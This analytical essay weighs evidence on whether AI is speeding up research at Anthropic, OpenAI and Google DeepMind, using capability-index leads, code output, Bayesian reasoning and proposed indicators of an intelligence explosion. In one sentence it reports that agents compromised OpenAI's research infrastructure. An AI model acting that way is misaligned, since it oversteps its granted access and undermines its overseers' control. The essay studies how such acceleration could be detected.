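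Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted version, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had written in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers an earlier date, METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

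Cotra also estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for AI to double overall progress. If training compute grows no faster than before, the whole acceleration has to come from algorithms. They would have to improve about 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds of earlier progress, or 3 times as fast if they supplied half. Cotra widens this range to between two and three because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. She then assumes that researchers and compute for experiments matter equally, so she squares the figure and finds that staff would have to work four to nine times as fast.

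Cotra's last step accounts for faster research using up the easy discoveries sooner, which means that keeping up the new pace takes more work every month. This brings her rough estimate of researcher uplift to 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12, which she finds a surprisingly good match. Their report is weak confirmation, though, because the developers in METR's earlier trial badly misjudged their own speed.

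In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) objects mainly to what Anthropic told the public. In August Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

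### Could something else explain the doubling?

Anthropic might have been late to a change that other labs had already made. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. This means that each lab sped up once, not that the frontier sped up twice. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's, which was large-scale reinforcement learning.

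This is the best objection to METR's attribution, and it fits the overall trend, in which the frontier has gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. But Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, well before its own trend steepened, so the delay would have to be in scaling up reinforcement learning rather than starting it. METR saw how much compute went into each kind of training and may have an answer that isn't public.

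A single jump could also look like a faster trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone who sees only the public models could argue that Anthropic jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. He rejects that argument because the unreleased models continue the faster trend. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one also fits well.

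dprkay also noticed that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes named hiring as one of the biggest factors. Another favoured an explanation that Anthropic blacked out, leaving only the label "non-AI factor".

These objections suggest that a twofold speed-up from AI alone is too high an estimate, but they still leave room for some speed-up. A factor between 1.3 and 1.7 seems reasonable. Even that would have surprised some specialists a year ago. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a factor between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026.

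### A separate estimate from code

Kwa's July estimate of researcher uplift, about 2.8, is based on the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic, not on benchmark scores. But code may be a poor substitute for the rest of research, in which case eight times as much of it would add little.

Kwa shows that, given the eightfold rise in code, the uplift depends less than one would expect on how well code substitutes for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers spend less of their time coding as coding gets faster, so producing eight times as much code takes a very large speed-up per hour. In one of Kwa's cases, the speed-up is 23-fold and coding falls to 17% of researchers' time, which frees so many hours for other work that the uplift is still 2.75. If code substitutes well, researchers spend 95% of their time coding, a speed-up of about fourfold per hour is enough, and the uplift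 is 3.07.

The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, Kwa gets an uplift of roughly 2.3 to 2.7. Correcting for wordy code lowers the uplift to about two. Kwa bases that correction on METR's earlier trial, in which developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks. Kwa settles on an uplift of roughly 2.5 and thinks help with tasks other than coding could push it higher.

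Kwa also gives code output for earlier quarters, so the same method can be applied to each. In the table, uplift is estimated as the square root of code output, Kwa's simplest formula, and converted into research speed-up using Redwood Research's central figures. The results are not corrected for wordy code.

| Quarter | Code output compared with 2021–2024 | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up |
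|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.5 |

The last figure is close to the 1.6 implied by METR's assessment, which is encouraging because the two start from different data. The first is much smaller, which supports METR's view that AI was not the only cause of the acceleration in late 2025. AI's contribution seems to have grown over the year, so its effect on the lead should have grown too.

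### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had still been less than the staff's total working time.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure counts running time, including that of agents that work in parallel and agents that other agents start. For each eight-hour human day, agents ran for a combined 24.8 hours. An agent that spends three hours making no progress adds as much to this total as one that spends three hours finding a serious bug.

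OpenAI's other figures come a little closer to measuring research. In August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a lot. Agents succeeded at researchers' tasks more often in July than in January, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

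One of the more convincing signs is that researchers ask one another for less help. Several teams held office hours for people with broken experiments, but attendance fell and one team stopped holding them. This suggests agents are removing a source of delay, though OpenAI has no estimate of how much faster its models improve as a result. It expects overall progress to increase more slowly than these measures.

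OpenAI's researchers were clearly getting substantial help from AI in the same months as Anthropic's. We don't know how much that help sped up OpenAI's progress, so the comparison has almost no evidence about the follower.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

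Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's most senior executives, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google's recent gains, as The News International reports in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two accounts are probably not both true, even though Google released stronger models between them. A lab's research can hardly have gone from no significant speed-up to a major one in about six weeks, and the models released in November must have been well under way in October. The October account deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend, while the interview account is an executive's explanation of a run of successful launches.

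### The three labs' scores

If Anthropic gained 15 ECI points a year until October 2025 and then 30 a year for thirteen months, it should have gained about 16 points more than a rival that stayed at 15 a year. Epoch AI's September data cover the first nine of those months.

| Lab | Best score, October 31, 2024 | Best score, October 31, 2025 | Best score, July 31, 2026 | Gain in the first 12 months | Gain in the next nine months |
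|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 134.3 | 146.9 | 162.5 | 12.6 | 15.6 |
| OpenAI | 136.6 | 150.3 | 161.7 | 13.7 | 11.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 132.7 | 145.8 | 154.6 | 13.1 | 8.8 |

Anthropic sped up by this measure, from 12.6 points a year to the equivalent of almost 21. Over nine months, a doubling should have put it 11 points further ahead of a rival whose pace hadn't changed, but it gained about four points on OpenAI and seven on Google. Because it had started more than three points behind OpenAI, it was less than one point ahead of OpenAI by the end of July.

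Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI did not last. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports Epoch AI scores of 166 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI had recalculated the index by then, but the score for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is in both sets, changed by only about a point. In mid-November, Epoch AI's two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Thirteen months after its progress was supposed to have doubled, Anthropic had gained about three points on OpenAI instead of 16.

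The Intelligence Index gives a more recent comparison for Google, though Index points are not ECI points. Anthropic was eight points ahead on October 27. The next day Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had opened only to selected users, took first place by two points (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 then put Anthropic five points ahead of Carbon and three ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) found Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, only slightly better than Carbon.

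Google's best score in the July data dated from February, so the gap had grown partly because Google had gone months without a stronger model. By the end of October, one release had closed the gap on the other index. Someone who compared the lead over Google with METR's estimate in July, before that release, could have taken the lead as confirmation of the estimate.

### Why Anthropic gained so little

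The shortfall against OpenAI comes mostly from Anthropic's own public scores. OpenAI's best score rose from 150.3 to 166 in about a year, which is close to the old rate. Anthropic's rose 17 points, from 146.9 to 164, while a trend of 29 points a year would have added well over 25. So the doubling that METR measured inside the company showed up only partly in its public scores, regardless of what rivals were doing.

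Unreleased models explain some of this. If public scores usually trail Anthropic's internal models by three and a half months, as they did with Mythos Preview, the public scores in November would reflect only nine and a half months of faster progress. Copying between the labs would shrink the gap further. The table adds these corrections one at a time, using the catch-up rate of 1 from the simple model.

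| Assumptions | Anthropic's expected gain on OpenAI after 13 months (points) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic twice as fast, OpenAI unchanged | 16.3 |
| The same, with public scores delayed by 3.5 months | 11.9 |
| The same delay, plus copying | 8.2 |
| Delay and copying, Anthropic only 1.4 times as fast | 3.3 |
| Delay and copying, Anthropic twice as fast, OpenAI 1.6 times as fast | 3.3 |

The last two rows both match the observed three-point lead. In one, METR's main figure is too high and OpenAI hasn't sped up at all. In the other, that figure is right and OpenAI has sped up a great deal. A regulator who wanted to know which is true couldn't find out from the lead alone.

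OpenAI's steady public scores count against a speed-up as large as 1.6, though OpenAI may have been holding models back too. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, after discovering on July 20 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. At the old rate, scores would rise about half a point in two weeks, so the pause can't have affected the comparison much.

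A doubling that started at full strength in October 2025 was a strong assumption. The quarterly figures from code output imply that AI had added only about four points to Anthropic's progress by the end of June 2026, even before allowing for the delay between research and release. Anthropic's gain on OpenAI at the end of July was about the same size. AI's contribution at Anthropic could account for that whole gain only if OpenAI got no help from its own agents, which is hard to believe given OpenAI's figures.

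Compute is a poor explanation for why Anthropic has gained only slightly on OpenAI, because Anthropic's compute has been growing faster, which if anything should have widened its lead. Anthropic's revenue, which pays for more chips, has also grown about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Compute better explains how Anthropic compares with Google, which credited compute for part of Gemini 4 Argon's score.

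The labs may also have improved at different things. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra leads overall, but Fable 5.1 is three points ahead of it in software engineering, which matters more for automating research. Kan and colleagues found a similar pattern on SemiAnalysis's GDPx benchmark, where GPT-6.2 Astra was ahead overall but weak at software engineering.

Even a lab's own index can miss how much a model helps the lab's researchers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for internal use. Anthropic found it noticeably more useful for its own work than Mythos 5, yet it scored only 1.5 points higher on the lab's index, AECI. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic hadn't bothered to give it the general skills that benchmarks test. A model like that could speed up research considerably without ever appearing in a public ranking.

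### A jump that AI did not cause

The lead can also change sharply when AI has contributed little to the change. In early March 2026, Anthropic's best public model was 3.6 ECI points behind OpenAI's. On April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which scaling01 placed more than two points ahead of OpenAI, a swing of about six points in a month. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview at 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate.

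Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances to find out whether AI had caused the jump. It concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the models of the time. It acknowledged that this was its most direct evidence but also the part it could least substantiate in public. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's analysis, adds that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well. It also notes that the slope of the index reflects what went into building a model, so the slope cannot show what the model then contributed to research.

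Anthropic had a motive to play down AI's part, because a doubling caused by AI would meet the threshold in its safety policy. But the timing supports its account. Staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by late February, so much of the research behind it must date from 2025, when AI had raised Anthropic's code output by a factor of 2.5 at most. METR later found that other factors probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, which also supports Anthropic's account.

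Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement and was only one point above the old trend. If access to Mythos Preview had already transformed Anthropic's research, Opus 4.7 might have been further above the trend, though two months is too short for much of the benefit to reach a finished model.

The six-point swing in the spring is larger than any later change in Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI. AI's contribution grew after that, according to METR. Between July and November, Anthropic went from just ahead of OpenAI to two points behind, then drew level again.

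## How to get more information out of the lead

A wider lead is evidence that AI is accelerating AI research only to the extent that it is more likely with that acceleration than without it. An analyst can get stronger evidence by choosing comparisons in which chips, secrecy and release dates have less effect on the lead.

### How much a wider lead should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let S be the hypothesis that AI has sped up the leader's research more than its followers', and let W be the observation that the lead has widened. Then

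P(S | W) = P(W | S) × P(S) / [P(W | S) × P(S) + P(W | not S) × P(not S)].

Suppose an observer starts out 50% confident in S. She thinks the lead would widen with probability 0.6 if S is true and 0.4 if it is false, because new chips or a well-timed release could also widen the lead. Seeing a wider lead should raise her confidence to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or only 60%. If she can rule out enough of the other causes to cut the 0.4 to 0.2, her confidence should rise to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

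The same controls make a steady lead more informative. If the lead failed to widen, her confidence would fall from 50% to 33% with the controls, but only to 40% without them.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1.5 without controls and 3 with them. Raising confidence from 50% to 90% takes six independent observations at a ratio of 1.5, but only two at a ratio of 3. Independent observations are scarce, since the model that leads in June often still leads in July. Three months of a wide lead may count as little more than one observation.

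A control can also remove part of what the observer is looking for. If correcting for chips cut the 0.4 to 0.2 but also cut the 0.6 to 0.3, the ratio would still be 1.5 and she would have gained nothing.

### Points as well as months

In the simple model, when both labs double their own rates, the gap doubles but the lag stays the same. Tracking both keeps an analyst from treating a steady lag as proof that AI has had no effect.

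If the capability gap grows while the time lag stays steady, that only shows that the frontier is moving faster. The frontier also sped up in 2024, with little help from AI in doing the research.

The gap also depends on which index an analyst uses. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version of the ECI differs from Epoch AI's because it contains more coding and agentic tasks, while progress in mathematics drives more of Epoch AI's at the top end. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because agentic coding matters more for starting a feedback loop. His point about relevance is good, but Anthropic chooses the tests in its own index. An analyst could follow both indices and commit in advance to a version of each.

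### Labs with similar computing power

Comparing labs whose compute is similar and growing at a similar rate removes the strongest ordinary explanation for a growing lead. Anthropic and Meta had similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025, so compute alone is unlikely to explain why Anthropic's models are so far ahead. Better staff or decisions could still explain it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are a closer match, but both have excellent AI assistants. Labs with similar compute tend to have similar models, so matching labs on compute often removes the difference in AI assistance whose effect we want to measure.

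Labs with similar total compute may also differ in how much of it they use for research. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points instead to growth in the compute used to run experiments. A lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of this compute, because otherwise their extra ideas go untested. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this growth reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

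Redwood Research's formula, which Tadepalli also uses, shows how this can happen. Suppose AI makes staff 2.5 times as fast and the lab increases its compute for experiments by the same factor. Algorithmic research then goes 2.5 times as fast. Without the extra compute, it would go only 2.5^0.55, or 1.66, times as fast, so AI alone accounts for 0.66 of the 1.5 increase, or 44%.

Research speed-up means the effect of AI with compute held fixed, so the lower share, which gives AI no credit for the chips, is the right one. Crediting AI for the chips too is reasonable for forecasting, since the lab would not have bought them otherwise. To calculate the lower share, an outsider would need to know how each lab divides its compute, and labs rarely disclose this.

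### Subjects where AI helps research a lot or a little

More chips or better staff should improve a lab's models in most subjects, while AI assistance probably speeds up some kinds of research more than others. An agent working alone can test a new way of training models to program, because a computer can check the results. Testing whether a model has better judgement usually requires people. If the lead widened in programming but stayed the same in tasks that require judgement, a general cause such as more chips would be a less likely explanation.

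In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests of public models with longer, more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So subjects do seem to differ in the way this comparison requires.

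Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answers. A leader that did more of it would pull ahead in programming and mathematics first, whether people or agents ran the research. Distillation causes a similar problem, because Chinese labs mostly copied Claude's skills in coding, tool use and long tasks. Anthropic's defences against copying should therefore widen the lead in the same subjects as a speed-up would. The contrast could also miss a real speed-up, because faster research that improved a model in every subject would leave it unchanged.

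Researchers can look for acceleration in public records of discoveries without measuring the lead. In an August 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for faster discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Another study in *Notes*, from April, classifies human and agent contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anyone can check such records, and in the contest an analyst can attribute each improvement to a person or an agent. But a contest with a small model and a fixed target is much simpler than research at a frontier lab.

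### Unreleased models

Including internal models separates a lab's research from its decisions about when to release the results. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Measuring a lead this way also requires the follower's internal scores. At 15 points a year, a model three and a half months ahead of the public ones would score about 4.4 points higher. Counting Anthropic's unreleased models but only OpenAI's public ones would therefore put Anthropic roughly that far ahead even if the two labs were level. Labs also decide which internal models to disclose, and could leave one out by calling it unfinished.

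Toner and colleagues suggest tracking the gap between a lab's internal and public models as a separate indicator. A long delay before release could mean that the lab is keeping its best model for its own research, but it could also mean that the lab is still testing the model for safety or lacks the chips to serve it.

### Sudden changes in access

A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control that affects some labs and not others. The November export rule could be one, because it threatens Chinese labs that rent chips abroad more than labs that own theirs. Both groups face American defences against distillation, so a difference between them would be easier to attribute to chips than a change in China's overall lag would be.

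The size of the difference could also indicate how much of the research AI has automated. Toner and colleagues expect compute to matter more as research becomes automated, because chips would then run the AI researchers as well as the experiments. By Redwood's formula, halving a lab's research compute would slow its algorithmic research to 73% (0.5^0.45) of the old pace if people did the research, and to about 50% if AI systems did all of it on the same chips.

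This difference would be hard to detect in published scores. For a lab that gained 10 ECI points a year from better algorithms, the two cases would be 2.3 points apart after a year, well within the uncertainty of a single model's score. The labs may also differ in other ways, and those that lose chips may rent them from labs that still have them. The labs also had warning of the rule and could have run their most important experiments early.

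Access to models can also change suddenly. If AI assistance speeds up research, a leader that gives its staff a much better model months before anyone else can use one should see its lead grow some months later. But the leader decides when to withhold a model, and may do so just after an unusual advance that could widen its lead anyway.

In either case, the analyst should write down the prediction beforehand, including the labs, the version of the index, the dates, the rule for deciding when a lab has caught up, and the result that would count against a speed-up. Results can depend heavily on the method, as METR's did for Anthropic, so an analyst who chose the method afterwards could too easily find one that gives the expected answer.

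### Better indicators inside the labs

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of automated AI research and its effects, most of which companies would have to collect. Compute efficiency, the yearly percentage fall in the compute needed to reach a given score, comes closest to measuring research speed. If AI helped researchers find better algorithms faster, compute efficiency should show a large and sustained improvement. But this metric can't separate AI's contribution from other causes, and it doesn't measure the highest score that models can reach. A lab might need less compute every year to reach 50% on a test while its best score stayed at 75%.

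The capital share of research spending is easier to calculate:

compute costs for research / total research spending × 100.

A lab's capital share should rise as AI systems take over work from staff, but it also rises when the lab trains a larger model. If a lab spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on everything else, its capital share is 80%. Spending another $5 billion on a bigger training run raises the share to 87%, even if people do as much of the research as before. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest combining the capital share with a breakdown of how the company uses its compute. A shift towards running agents inside the company, especially relative to serving customers, would be better evidence of automation than a bigger training run.

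To measure how researchers spend their time, they propose software that classifies the activity on a person's screen. They would consider it strong evidence of automation if researchers spent less time writing code and designing experiments and more time directing AI and reviewing its work. However, hours don't measure output, and the software would miss ideas that people have away from their screens, such as on a walk.

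Controlled experiments come closest to isolating AI's effect. Chan and colleagues propose comparing people working alone, people working with AI and AI working alone on the same research tasks. METR's early-2025 trial made a simpler comparison and found that AI slowed software developers down. METR (2026) reported in February that developers from that trial were now taking an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

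Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI probably sped up the developers, because the people and tasks missing from the experiment may be the ones that benefit most. This problem could get worse as AI improves, if the most enthusiastic users become less willing to work without it.

Staff surveys are easy to run but give much weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's survey on model use gave little evidence about the level of risk, citing the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

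| Indicator | Who holds the data | How it could mislead or be gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in public scores | Anyone | Labs tune models to known tests or hold models back |
| Compute efficiency | Labs; outsiders can estimate it | Labs choose favourable tests or training runs |
| Capital share | Labs | Labs move costs between research and products |
| Use of compute | Labs; outsiders can estimate it roughly | Labs classify research agents as product work |
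| Researchers' time | Labs | Staff behave differently when software tracks them |
| Controlled experiments | Whoever runs them | Organizers choose tasks that suit AI, or don't |
| Staff surveys | Labs | Staff give the answer their employer would like |
| Merged code | Labs | Agents write longer code for the same job |

Labs have reasons to distort these figures in both directions. A company looking for investors may exaggerate its automation, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company worried about government intervention may understate it. They suggest that independent organizations help check the figures and that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

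Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, that labs are best placed to track research automation. But they expect labs to be reluctant to share such data unless their competitors do too. Outside testers can measure the lead by running the public models themselves, although it is a much more indirect measure of research. The report calls inference from indirect signals "far less reliable", but also recommends combining several imperfect measures instead of relying on one.

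### Could any indicator give advance warning?

Toner and colleagues describe a July 2025 workshop that considered an extreme case, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. They conclude that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to measure or forecast automated research. They add that an explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

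Better data might not settle the question, because people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau can both explain away contrary evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools. When AI automates more tasks, someone expecting a plateau can reply that those were the easy ones. Similarly, people who expect an explosion can attribute a steady lead to copying, and people who expect a plateau can attribute a growing lead to chips.

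The workshop arranged research skills in four ascending levels: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. Full automation requires the top two, but Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for either. They warn that evidence of progress on those skills might appear only shortly before full automation, and suggest watching how quickly AI advances through the lower levels. METR's evaluation-design task is an early attempt to test the third level. The models failed it, which is modest evidence against imminent full automation, although it is a single task.

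Chan and colleagues describe a related danger. If AI did nearly all of the research but people still had to set its direction, progress could stay slow. Automating that last task might then greatly speed up progress but barely change most of the metrics.

The participants still thought indicators were worth collecting. Toner and colleagues mark three as both especially valuable and feasible: the length of tasks AI can complete, direct measurements of research progress, and researchers' own impressions. Their list, which they call incomplete, does not include one lab's lead over another. They do expect that highly automated research could leave open-weight models further behind the models labs use internally. Public scores might not show this gap because it involves internal models.

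### Reading the lead together with compute

In a steady state, the gap divided by the lag gives the leader's rate of progress, so if the lag grows while the gap stays the same, the frontier has slowed. The ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's then helps narrow down the cause.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, the American lead over China grew in both points and months. China's share of the world's AI compute was falling at the end of 2025, so the compute ratio probably rose too. That puts the period in the second row of the table, where more chips could explain the whole change.

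| Lag | Gap in points | Compute ratio | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Flat | AI sped up the leader more than the follower; copying became harder; or the leader had better staff or ideas |
| Up | Up | Up | More chips explain the change, with or without help from AI |
| Flat | Up | Flat | Both labs sped up, through AI or a shared new method; or only the leader did and copying became easier |
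| Flat | Up | Up | More chips or AI sped up the leader, and the follower kept pace through faster copying or research |
| Up | Flat | Flat | Progress slowed at both labs, even if AI was helping |
| Up | Flat | Up | Progress slowed at both labs, despite the leader's extra chips |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | Neither lab's public pace changed, though unreleased models could hide a speed-up |
| Flat | Flat | Up | The leader's extra chips went to customers, or have not yet produced a public model |
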